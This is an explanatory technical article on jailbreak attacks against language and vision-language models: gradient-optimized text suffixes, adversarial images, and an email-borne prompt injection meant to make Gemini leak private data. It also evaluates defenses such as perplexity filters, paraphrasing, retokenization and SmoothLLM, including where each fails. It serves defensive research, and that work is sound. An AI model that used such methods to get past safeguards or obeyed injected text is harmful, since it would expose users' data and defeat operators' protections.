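# Filtering optimized text suffixes and detecting adversarial jailbreak images

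## What are optimized suffixes and jailbreak images, and what must a filter decide?

Optimized suffixes and jailbreak images are inputs that get a language model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. A suffix is a string of text, found by a computer search, that an attacker pastes after a harmful request. A jailbreak image is a picture that the attacker uploads with the request, after a search has adjusted its pixels. Researchers published the first widely studied examples of both in the summer of 2023. Most early suffixes were gibberish, and simple filters caught them, but images have been harder to screen.

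Both attacks target aligned models, which here means only models trained to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. After its initial training, a model mostly continues text in the style of the internet. As *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) explains, developers then tune it on examples of instructions with good answers and on human judgments about which of its answers are better. This tuning makes refusal the most probable reply to certain kinds of prompts, but it adds no rule that blocks a topic, so a different prompt may make another reply more probable.

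The model assigns those probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token in the sequence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the whole sequence to compute how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In a chat, the attacker controls only the user's message, because the software puts its own markers around each turn.

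### How a picture reaches the language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also accepts images. A separate neural network, the vision encoder, cuts the image into patches and produces a vector for each. A much smaller component, the projector, converts these vectors to the size and format of token embeddings. The resulting visual tokens go into the same sequence as the embedded text, and the language model processes them together. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this design as typical of current models.

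The projector can be very simple. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open model whose projector was a single matrix multiplication. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that also compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token. Google's Gemma 3 turns an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patch vectors and pools them into 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

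A visual token need not match any word in the vocabulary, so an image can put the language model into states that no typed sentence produces. The calculation from pixels to reply probabilities is also differentiable, so an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how a slight change to any pixel would change the probability of any answer.

### One objective, two kinds of search

Write $x$ for everything the attacker sends and $y$ for a piece of text that the attacker would like to get back. Both attacks look for an $x$ that makes the following number, the loss, as small as possible:

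$$L(x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model replies with $y$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 4.6 if the model gives the target a probability of 1 percent, and about 0.1 if the probability is 90 percent.

The target is usually just the opening of a compliant answer. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, explain that a harmful question has too many possible answers for it to make sense to target one word for word, and that a model that has started to comply tends to continue. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), leaves the harmful request intact and changes only the suffix. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*,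 used the same loss to optimize images, with a small collection of harmful sentences as the target. The effect extended well beyond those sentences. The open model MiniGPT-4 complied with about 50 percent of their test instructions on violence and crime when given an ordinary picture, and with 80 percent or more when given the optimized pictures.

The search works differently for images and text. An attacker can use the gradient of the loss to estimate which way to change each number in the input and roughly how much that would help. Pixel values can be changed in small steps this way, but tokens can't, because there is nothing between two tokens in the vocabulary. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. It then runs the model on a sample of them to measure their actual effect on the loss, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

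Qi and colleagues ran a text search and an image search on the same model with the same loss. The text search took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss than the image search, even when the image search could make only small changes. This probably overstates the difference, since their text search used an older method that Zou and colleagues found far weaker than GCG. Qi and colleagues also warned that better text searches might narrow the gap.

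In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested existing text optimizers on Vicuna, an aligned open model, and got it to produce toxic phrases in at most 8 percent of attempts. Image attacks on several open VLMs succeeded every time. To check whether the low text figure meant that alignment resisted text attacks, the team used a smaller model to build test cases where brute force had already found a working string. The better of the two optimizers failed to find a solution in almost nine out of ten cases, so the low figure was evidence of a weak search and little evidence of the model's robustness. The team conjectured that a better text attack would succeed, and a month later GCG drew harmful answers from Vicuna on 99 of 100 test requests.

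### How much may the attacker change?

Research on image attacks usually limits how much any pixel value may differ from the original picture. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 16/255 a value of 100 may end up anywhere between 84 and 116. The convention comes from work on image classifiers, which showed that a picture could look unchanged to a person and still be misclassified.

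Jailbreak attackers have much less reason to disguise an image because they usually upload it themselves and, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a malicious user has nobody to hide from. When a third party plants the input, for example in an email that somebody else's AI assistant will read, an odd-looking picture may reveal the attack. Qi and colleagues tested images under several perturbation budgets, as well as images with no budget that began as random noise. They note that a jailbreak image need not be imperceptible, so a defense that guarantees safety only up to some small ε does not cover images with larger changes.

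Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) reach the same view for text in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They argue that people do not check what others type into a chatbot, and that the length limit is too generous to constrain an attacker. They propose computation as the realistic constraint, because GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much of it as a typical attack on an image classifier. On that view, a defense has some value even if it only increases the computation the search needs.

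A perturbation budget is a rule for experiments. A deployed filter receives one picture and has no original to compare it with. Knowing that someone had edited the picture wouldn't help much either, since people crop, compress and retouch harmless photographs all the time. The filter has to judge whether the input will push the model towards an answer it should withhold.

### Where a defense can step in

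An operator can block attacks in three ways. The first is to run a detector on each prompt or image and stop those it flags. The second is to alter every input, suspicious or not, in the hope of breaking the attack while keeping the meaning. For text, this can mean rewording the prompt, and for images, adding noise and then cleaning it up, which is usually called purification. The third is to check the model's output before the user sees it.

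A detector can wrongly reject an honest user's input. Altering inputs usually makes answers a little worse for everyone, because the model receives a slightly different question or a slightly blurred picture. An output check works regardless of how the attack got in, but it needs a reliable judge of harm, and Qi and colleagues found that two automatic toxicity classifiers gave noticeably different figures for the same set of answers. All three defenses also depend on an operator who controls the system, since someone who runs an open model on a private computer can leave the filter out.

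Surveys also list retraining the model as a defense. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, sort defenses into changing the prompt, evaluating the response and fine-tuning the model. Jain and colleagues sort them into detection, preprocessing and adversarial training, which means training the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Because a single suffix could take hours to make, Jain and colleagues trained on harmful prompts written by people instead, and the suffixes still worked about 95 percent of the time.

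### Scores, thresholds and rates

Most detectors reduce an input to one number and flag it if the number exceeds a threshold. For example, Jain and colleagues scored prompts by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test collection, so all of those requests pass the filter by design. The filter is meant to detect machine-made text, and the model's own training has to handle harmful requests.

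Two rates describe the result. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, so a detector that stops 99 of 100 suffixes has a rate of 99 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and here the perplexity filter flagged about one ordinary prompt in ten. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either one is of little use without the other.

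The false positive rate is especially important because attacks are rare. If a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, a detector with the two rates just given will flag 99 attacks and roughly 100,000 harmless prompts. Only about one flagged prompt in a thousand is an attack, which is tolerable if a flag leads to a second check but unworkable if it leads to a refusal.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the usual measure for defenses that alter the input and for whole systems. It is the share of attack attempts that get the model to give the harmful answer. If a system has a detector, an attempt should count as a success only if it passes the detector and still works on the model.

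Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) compare unlike things. An ASR depends on the requests, what the attacker may do, the judge who decides what counts as success, and how the experimenters combine repeated tries. For example, if an attack works on one try in ten and the tries are independent, it will work at least once in ten tries about 65 percent of the time. Judges also make mistakes. Carlini and colleagues counted a reply as toxic if it contained a certain word, so they counted as a success a reply in which Vicuna swore and then said it was only joking.

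An attack's success rate should also be compared with how often the model answers the same requests without a suffix. Jain and colleagues measured the 79 percent above for GCG suffixes on Vicuna, which answered only 5 percent of the requests without one. On Alpaca, a model with little safety training, the attack reached 96 percent, but Alpaca answered 95 percent of the requests without a suffix, so the higher rate is little evidence that the suffixes work.

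### What the attacker knows

The same defense can look strong or useless depending on how much the attacker knows about it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the standard terms for these levels of knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, as when both the model and the filter are open for download. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, as with a commercial chatbot. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. For example, they might know that the operator rewords every prompt, but not which model does the rewording.

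Limiting attackers to black-box access gives only partial protection, because attacks developed on one model can also work on others. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on open models and then tested them on the 2023 versions of commercial ones. The suffixes succeeded up to 84 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 2 percent of the time on Anthropic's Claude.

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defense being tested. Against a perplexity filter, for example, the attacker would search for a suffix that works and also has low perplexity. NIST treats adaptive attacks as part of white-box testing, but an attacker who knows only roughly how a filter works can still tailor an attack to it. A researcher with full access may also run only existing attacks that weren't designed for that filter.

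Researchers disagree about how much a fair test should let the attacker know. Jain and colleagues regard white-box robustness as an aspiration and would concentrate on the grey-box case. They argue that companies keep their models secret, and that an attacker who had the weights could train the refusals away and would not need a suffix. This argument is good for language models but weaker for filters, whose general design is often public. NIST defends white-box tests because they show the worst case. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which re-examines a defense that reads a model's internal activity, calls adaptive testing a prerequisite for any credible safety claim, since tests without it overestimate robustness.

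That strictness comes from experience with images. For a decade researchers had proposed ways to detect or clean manipulated pictures, and most failed once someone seriously tried to break them. Jain and colleagues tested the same kinds of defense on text and were surprised at how well filtering and preprocessing worked. With the optimizers then available, even an attacker who knew about the perplexity filter had trouble getting past it and jailbreaking the model at the same time. They could not tell whether text is easier to defend than images or whether attacks on text had yet to catch up, and they wrote that much better text optimizers would put language models in roughly the same position as computer vision.

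## How does a perplexity filter catch a gibberish suffix, and what does it cost?

A perplexity filter runs each prompt through a language model and measures how badly the model predicts it. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable because grammar and topic limit what can come next. A GCG suffix is hard to predict because the search favours tokens that make the target answer more likely and ignores whether they fit the surrounding text. The filter relies entirely on this unpredictability, which is a side effect of the search.

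### From token probabilities to a score

For a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the scoring model gives each token after reading everything before it. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of $p$, which is about 3 for a probability of 5 percent and about 9 for a probability of 1 in 8,100. The formula averages the surprisals and exponentiates the result. A perplexity of 20 means that the average surprisal is the same as if each token had been chosen from 20 equally likely options. The filter flags a prompt if its perplexity exceeds a threshold.

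Perplexity measures only how predictable a text is, so meaningless text can also score low. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran GCG from its usual starting point, a row of 20 exclamation marks. Prompts that still ended in that row had a perplexity below 18, because a language model assigns a high probability to another exclamation mark after several in a row. These prompts did no harm in the team's tests.

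Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a suffix. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of 3, followed by a 20-token suffix with an average of 9. The surprisals add up to 540 + 180 = 720, which is 3.6 per token, and the perplexity is about 37. Without the suffix it would be about 20. Many harmless prompts also score 37, so a threshold low enough to catch this one would block them too.

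Windowed perplexity deals with the problem by splitting the prompt into short stretches, scoring each one and keeping the highest score. A 10-token window inside the suffix has an average surprisal of 9 and a perplexity of about 8,100. If the windows are laid end to end, a 20-token suffix always fills at least one of them, but a 10-token suffix may straddle two. At worst, each of those two windows holds five suffix tokens and five ordinary ones, and the highest score drops to about 400.

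Shorter windows would avoid the straddling, but a couple of rare words could then push a harmless window over the threshold. Longer windows again dilute the suffix's perplexity with that of the ordinary text around it. A harmless prompt is also more likely to be flagged if it is long, because it has more windows and only one needs to exceed the threshold.

### Jain and colleagues' test

Jain and colleagues tested the plain and windowed filters on five open chat models with six or seven billion parameters each. GCG had optimized the 20-token suffixes on two of these models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The windowed filter used 10-token windows, and its threshold was the highest score of any single window in AdvBench. The plain filter's threshold also came from AdvBench.

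The plain and windowed filters both blocked every attacked prompt on four of the five models. On ChatGLM, the windowed filter blocked them all and the plain filter let 1 percent through. The result matters most for Vicuna, Falcon and Guanaco, where the suffixes had worked between 70 and 96 percent of the time. They had worked only 4 percent of the time on ChatGLM and 12 percent on MPT, so there was much less for a filter to stop.

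The suffixes in this test were easy for the plain filter to detect because AdvBench requests are short, so the suffix made up a large part of each prompt. If the request in the example above had been 15 tokens long instead of 180, the perplexity of the whole prompt would have been about 620 instead of 37. The test is therefore good evidence that the filter catches a suffix attached to a one-line request, but weak evidence that it would catch one at the end of a long document.

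To measure the cost, the team ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a standard set of ordinary instructions. On average 93.7 percent of these harmless prompts passed the plain filter and 91.1 percent passed the windowed one. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Scoring model | Harmless prompts flagged, plain filter | Harmless prompts flagged, windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
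| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Checking prompts in windows nearly tripled the false alarms on Guanaco and slightly reduced them on ChatGLM and MPT. This difference probably comes largely from how the team set the thresholds. Each threshold depends on the single request or window with the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful sentences, which doesn't show how high the perplexity of a harmless prompt can be. A threshold set this way may be far below the scores of real suffixes and flag many harmless prompts without catching more suffixes.

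### A million prompts

In the earlier example, a service receives a million prompts, 100 of them attacks. Even if the plain filter catches all 100, its average rate of 6.3 percent means about 62,900 false alarms. The windowed filter's average rate would mean about 88,700.

The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01 percent for false alarms not to outnumber detected attacks. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are too few to show whether a filter achieves that, because a single false alarm is already a rate of 0.12 percent.

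When attacks are more common, a larger share of the prompts that a perplexity filter flags are real attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, cite logs of real deployments in which 3 to 10 percent of inputs were toxic or unsafe. But that figure includes unsafe inputs written in plain language, which a perplexity filter doesn't catch. The share of inputs with an optimized suffix could be far smaller.

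Jain and colleagues suggested sending high-perplexity prompts to other defenses instead of refusing them, or using the filter's flags to help identify malicious users. However, 62,900 follow-up checks would still take extra work.

Other detectors have flagged fewer harmless prompts. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content, flagged 11 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, or 1.4 percent, and two other detectors flagged one each. Low rates like these can mean that a detector is permissive, and *HE-Guardrail* gives that explanation for the two lowest. Still, a perplexity filter did worse than Llama Guard on the same harmless prompts in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), handling 88 percent of them correctly compared with Llama Guard's 98 percent.

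### Adding the length of the prompt

Alon and Kamfonas investigated what caused the false alarms. They made 1,407 attack prompts with GCG and collected about 175,000 harmless ones from seven datasets, including reading-comprehension questions, programming tasks and people's conversations with GPT-4. They scored all the prompts with GPT-2, a small open model from 2019.

Nearly 90 percent of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all exceeded 200 once those still ending in exclamation marks were excluded. Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These tended to be single words or short phrases, especially ones with foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. A three-word message gives the model almost no context, so one surprising word dominates the average. Some one-word replies, such as "yes" and "continue", produced no valid score.

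This made it hard to choose a threshold. At 1,000 the filter misses about one attack in ten. Alon and Kamfonas also tried 400, which catches more attacks, but the overall result was worse because more harmless prompts crossed the line. They judged each filter by its F2 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks flagged) and gives recall more weight:

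$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The threshold of 400 scored 83.3 percent and the threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2 percent, close to the best any single threshold could do.

Their remedy was to use the length of the prompt as well. A GCG prompt contains a full request and a long suffix, so it can't be very short, whereas the harmless prompts with enormous perplexities usually are. Length also helps at the other end of the scale, because the same suffix raises the average less in a longer prompt. In the earlier example, a request of $m$ ordinary tokens followed by the 20-token suffix has

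$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = 3 + \frac{120}{m + 20}$$

A perplexity that is normal for a 10-token prompt can be suspicious for a 100-token one. The team trained a classifier on perplexity and length using LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, so the perplexity cutoff could change with length.

The classifier's F2 score was 94.2 percent. According to the results table, it caught 355 of 359 working-style GCG prompts in the test data, although the accompanying text says people wrote every prompt it missed. The published scores imply fewer than 20 false alarms among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts, a rate below 0.1 percent. That is far lower than the rates in Jain and colleagues' test, but the two are hard to compare. The classifier was trained on attacks generated by the same program, with the same settings, as the ones in its test. Most of the harmless prompts came from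 collections made for training or testing models, and Alon and Kamfonas wanted data closer to real use.

The classifier missed all 23 test-set jailbreaks that people had written by hand for GPT-4. Their perplexities were as low as those of ordinary text, and their length didn't distinguish them from it either.

### Labelling single tokens

A perplexity score for a whole prompt or a window does not show exactly where a suffix begins. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead labels each token as ordinary or adversarial, taking its neighbours into account because twenty surprising tokens in a row are much more suspicious than a single one, which may be a rare name.

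Their method compares two explanations for each token. Either it came from ordinary language, in which case the scoring model supplies its probability $p_{0,i}$, or somebody drew it at random from all printable tokens, in which case every token has the same probability $p_{1,i}$. The label $c_i$ is 0 for ordinary and 1 for adversarial. The method chooses the labels that minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[(1-c_i)\log p_{0,i} + c_i \log p_{1,i}\big] + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |c_{i+1} - c_i| + \mu \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

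The first sum measures how poorly the chosen labels explain the tokens. The second adds a penalty $\lambda$ each time the label changes between adjacent tokens, which discourages isolated flags. The third adds $\mu$ for each token labelled adversarial, so a lower $\mu$ makes the detector flag tokens more readily.

The default settings were λ = 20 and μ = −1. Assuming 50,000 printable tokens, a randomly drawn token has a surprisal of about 10.8. A rare name with a surprisal of 15 in the middle of a normal sentence adds a penalty of 15 if labelled ordinary. Labelling it adversarial adds 10.8 − 1, plus 40 for switching the label on and off again, or about 50, so the method labels it ordinary. A suffix of 20 tokens with an average surprisal of 12 at the end of a prompt has a penalty of 240 as ordinary text. As an adversarial stretch, its penalty is 20 × 9.8 = 196, plus 20 for the one switch,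 or 216, so the method flags it. The milder suffix from the earlier example, with an average surprisal of 9, has a penalty of only 180 as ordinary text, so the method would miss it at these settings. Catching it would require a lower μ.

Nothing comes before the first token of a prompt, so it nearly always looks surprising, and early versions often flagged it by mistake. Hu and colleagues therefore gave both explanations the same probability for that token, so that its label depends on the neighbouring token. A second version of the method replaces the yes-or-no labels with probabilities, for each token and for the whole prompt. Both versions need only one pass of the scoring model, and the time to find the labels grows in proportion to the prompt's length.

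With the smallest GPT-2, which runs on an ordinary processor in under a gigabyte of memory, both versions correctly classified every prompt as attacked or plain. In the default setup, they marked 98 percent of the adversarial tokens, and about 90 percent of the tokens they marked were adversarial. Larger scoring models located the suffix's boundaries more precisely, but detection of whole prompts was already perfect.

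That perfect result comes from only 107 attacked prompts and 107 plain ones. Zero false alarms in 107 plain prompts is compatible with a true rate of almost 3 percent, which would mean nearly 30,000 false alarms in the million-prompt service. The plain prompts were natural-language queries from GCG's own test collection, without the code or one-word replies that had caused problems for Alon and Kamfonas. The experiment shows that neighbouring tokens help locate a suffix, but it doesn't establish the false positive rate on real traffic.

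### The test on Gemini

Google DeepMind tried perplexity filtering on its own commercial models. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, studied attacks in which a third party plants text in an email. The text is meant to make Gemini send private information to the attacker when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. The filter scored only the retrieved email because that was the part the attacker controlled.

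The team set the threshold from the other direction. Jain and colleagues had fixed it using harmful requests and then counted the false alarms. Shi and colleagues chose a false positive rate on harmless emails first and then measured how many attacks the filter caught. Against Beam Search, an automated attack that produces unreadable text, the results were:

| Target of the attack | Attacks detected | Harmless emails flagged |
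|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with attacks optimized on Gemma 2 | 90% | 0.56% |

Windows of 20 tokens gave the best trade-off in this data, detecting 81 percent of attacks with no false alarms and about 90 percent when half a percent of harmless emails were flagged. So a filter that almost never flags harmless text can still stop most unreadable attacks, but it misses between a tenth and a third of them. Jain and colleagues' filter detected nearly all attacks but had a much higher false positive rate, though their test also used different attacks and harmless texts.

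Shi and colleagues found that the filter did poorly against readable attacks such as Actor Critic, for which they give no detection rate. They also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics have high perplexity and may set off false alarms. A threshold and window size that work for chatty emails may therefore fail on a programmer's inbox. Harmless emails also vary less than what people type into a chatbot, so the false positive rates in the table are probably lower than they would be for chatbot messages.

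In a larger test, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of readable jailbreak attacks, 346 of which had succeeded. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. Lowering the threshold further would help little, because readable jailbreaks can have lower perplexity than harmless prompts.

### Measurements and products in 2026

Alshaalan and Rodrigues deliberately made the task hard. For each of six open models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families, they assembled 1,012 attack prompts, 200 from GCG and the rest from four later methods. They then picked 1,012 harmless prompts, some not in English, whose whole-prompt perplexities matched those of three attacks designed for fluency.

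They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Whole-prompt perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51 because the team deliberately chose harmless prompts that would make this score useless. Windowed perplexity still reached 0.77 to 0.91, so the attacks contained short stretches of unlikely text that were hidden in the whole-prompt average.

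The best window length was one token for two of the models, 10 tokens for three and 15 for one. Windows of 20 tokens consistently did worse because they mixed too much ordinary text into the score. The windowed filters also raised many false alarms. On the smaller Llama 2 model, with thresholds that balanced precision and recall, 34 to 45 percent of the prompts they flagged were harmless. Half of all prompts in that test were attacks, so the share would be higher in real traffic, where attacks are much rarer.

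These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't directly show how well a filter would protect a current commercial model. The protected model's age may matter less for gibberish suffixes, because the filter scores the text itself and can use an unrelated model to do so.

NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a feature of NeMo Guardrails, describes a perplexity filter that uses a larger version of GPT-2. The filter scores the beginning and end of any input longer than 20 words, so it avoids the many false alarms that short replies cause. At the default threshold of about 1,846, it catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts and flags 0.04 percent of a mixed set of inputs that are not jailbreaks. In the million-prompt service, it would catch about 98 attacks and raise about 400 false alarms, so about one flag in five would be genuine.

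The filter might catch a smaller share of new attacks, because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among the same 50 attacks it tested, which guarantees that 49 of them reach it. The filter is also meant only for English, and NVIDIA warns of significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code. Even so, the filter's low false-alarm rate suggests that many of the false alarms in Jain and colleagues' test came from a threshold far lower than gibberish requires.

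According to Shi and colleagues, a service may need no extra computation for the filter if it reuses probabilities that its main model already calculates. NVIDIA's separate scoring model took about a tenth of a second per prompt on a graphics processor and about two seconds on an ordinary processor, averaged over prompts of very different lengths. If the separate detector stops responding, the software lets every request through without showing the user an error, so an operator who does not monitor the detector may not notice that prompts are no longer being filtered.

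Some newer systems still use a perplexity filter for the one job it does well, catching gibberish. *SCI-Defense* (2026) defends language models that rank products or web pages against sellers who try to manipulate the ranking. Its main component looks for manipulative persuasion, which gibberish doesn't contain, so the system also runs a windowed filter like Jain and colleagues'. This filter uses GPT-2 to score 10 tokens at a time, which makes a short string of gibberish stand out even in a long, otherwise natural product description.

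## Why do paraphrasing, retokenization and random edits disable a suffix?

The search that makes a GCG suffix unpredictable also makes it fragile. GCG tests each replacement token with all the others in place, so the finished suffix works as one exact sequence, and the search does not favour suffixes that would survive a small change. People can misspell, shorten or reword an ordinary request, and a language model will usually still respond appropriately. Altering every prompt should therefore disrupt attacks more than ordinary requests.

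Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured this fragility in *SmoothLLM*. Their GCG suffixes averaged about 100 characters and worked 98 percent of the time on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2. Randomly changing a tenth of the characters in each suffix could cut the success rate to below 1 percent. Changing one character often replaces a token with several different ones, because the text no longer matches the original token. In a separate test, the cruder method of deleting every word that wasn't in a dictionary reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 58 to 10 percent.

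### Rewording the prompt

Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt in at most 100 tokens and gave the protected model only the paraphrase. They took the idea from image defenses that regenerate a picture with a generative model. In one example, the prompt was a request for a script to hijack a self-driving car, followed by a suffix. The paraphrase kept the request but not the suffix, and Vicuna refused it.

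| Model | Success rate with suffix | With suffix, after paraphrasing | Without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing made the suffixes almost useless on Vicuna and Guanaco, but it hardly helped Alpaca, which answers nearly all of these requests even without a suffix. Removing a suffix leaves the harmful request in place, so at best this kind of preprocessing restores the model's unattacked behaviour. Alpaca did answer slightly fewer requests than it did without an attack, but only because the paraphrasing model, GPT-3.5, had safety training that sometimes led it to refuse to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

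An operator whose model rarely refuses anything therefore gains little from rewording prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* found that the success of readable jailbreaks also depends on the model. Without any defense, four of its six open models refused all 100 single-message attacks, while Phi-4 answered 24 percent and Granite 4.1 answered 56 percent. These two models accounted for nearly all the successful single-message attacks under every defense tested.

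Paraphrasing also made the answers worse, lowering performance on AlpacaEval by about 10 percent for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15 percent for Guanaco. One reason was that GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received that answer as its prompt and replied by thanking the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspect that the loss would be larger for prompts containing worked examples for the model to imitate.

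The loss matters less if the operator paraphrases only flagged prompts, since a false alarm then leads to a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal. At the plain perplexity filter's false positive rate of 6.3 percent, a 10 percent loss on each flagged prompt would average about 0.6 percent over all harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues confirmed that an attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model can optimize text against it.

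### Splitting words differently

Retokenization changes how the tokenizer divides the text without changing the text itself. Many language models use byte pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges, ordered by priority. In an example from *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019), the tokenizer starts with the nine letters of "unrelated", builds "un" and "related", and then joins them into one token. BPE-dropout skips some merges at random, so the same word may end up as "un", "relat" and "ed". A dropout rate of 0 gives normal tokenization, and a rate of 1 leaves every character separate.

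Provilkov and colleagues designed BPE-dropout for training translation models, usually with a dropout rate of 0.1, and turned it off after training. Jain and colleagues applied it to the prompts of trained chat models. They reasoned that a suffix relies on a particular combination of tokens, whereas models have often seen ordinary words split into fragments because their training text contains misspellings.

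Retokenization worked much less well than paraphrasing. At the best dropout rate, 0.4, the suffixes' success rate fell from 79 to 52 percent on Vicuna and from 95 to 52 percent on Guanaco. It did not fall on Falcon, which answered most of the requests even without a suffix. A likely reason is that retokenization keeps all the letters of the suffix and many of its tokens.

Retokenization also weakened the models' refusals. When harmful requests had no suffix, Vicuna answered 6 percent of them under normal tokenization and 11 percent at a BPE-dropout rate of 0.4. Jain and colleagues think safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests in their usual tokens but carries over poorly to unusual ones. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) supports this explanation with evidence that an unusual tokenization can get past a model's refusals while keeping the request's meaning. Jain and colleagues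 suggest also using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning so that models learn to refuse however the text is split, but they did not test this.

Honest users would notice the change too. AlpacaEval's win rate, the share of answers that a judge prefers to a reference model's, fell from 54.4 to 47.6 percent for Vicuna and from 53.2 to 48.9 percent for Guanaco. The prompts also use more tokens. Higher dropout rates can make a prompt unintelligible. At a rate of 0.8, Vicuna replied to one attacked prompt that it wasn't sure what the user was asking.

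### Voting over altered copies

A single random edit may miss the part of the suffix that matters. SmoothLLM, Robey and colleagues' defense, therefore makes several copies of the prompt and alters each one separately. It changes a fixed percentage of the characters, which can be anywhere in the prompt because the suffix's location is unknown. It can insert random characters, swap existing ones for random ones, or overwrite one continuous patch. The model answers every copy, and a judge sorts the answers into refusals and compliant replies. SmoothLLM then returns an answer from the majority. Some detectors, such as JailGuard, instead compare the answers with one another.

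The benefit of voting depends on how often one altered copy defeats the attack. If that probability is $\alpha$ and there are $N$ copies, the defense succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{N/2 \,\le\, j \,\le\, N} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

Here $j$ is the number of copies that defeat the attack, so the sum is the chance that at least half of them do. With $\alpha$ = 0.8, a single copy stops 80 percent of attacks and ten copies stop about 99.4 percent. But voting helps only against attacks that a single edit usually breaks. If an attack survives 70 percent of the edits, so that $\alpha$ = 0.3, voting over ten copies raises its success rate to about 85 percent.

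SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1 percent on both Vicuna and Llama 2 when it swapped characters in more than six copies of the prompt. Using only two copies, with 10 percent of the characters swapped, reduced the rate to 13.9 percent on Vicuna and 3.1 percent on Llama 2.

With few copies, heavier edits sometimes seemed to make the attack more successful. Robey and colleagues traced this to the judge, which checked for stock refusal phrases. When the edits ruined the prompt, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and the judge counted this as compliance.

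#### What the guarantee assumes

Robey and colleagues also calculated a guaranteed success rate. They assumed that a suffix is $k$-unstable, meaning that it stops working exactly when at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Under this assumption, $\alpha$ is the chance that the random edits change at least $k$ characters in the suffix. For example, suppose a prompt has 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix, and the defense swaps 16. On average, about nine of the swaps fall in the suffix. If $k$ is 8, then $\alpha$ is about 0.8, and ten copies give the more than 99 percent protection calculated above.

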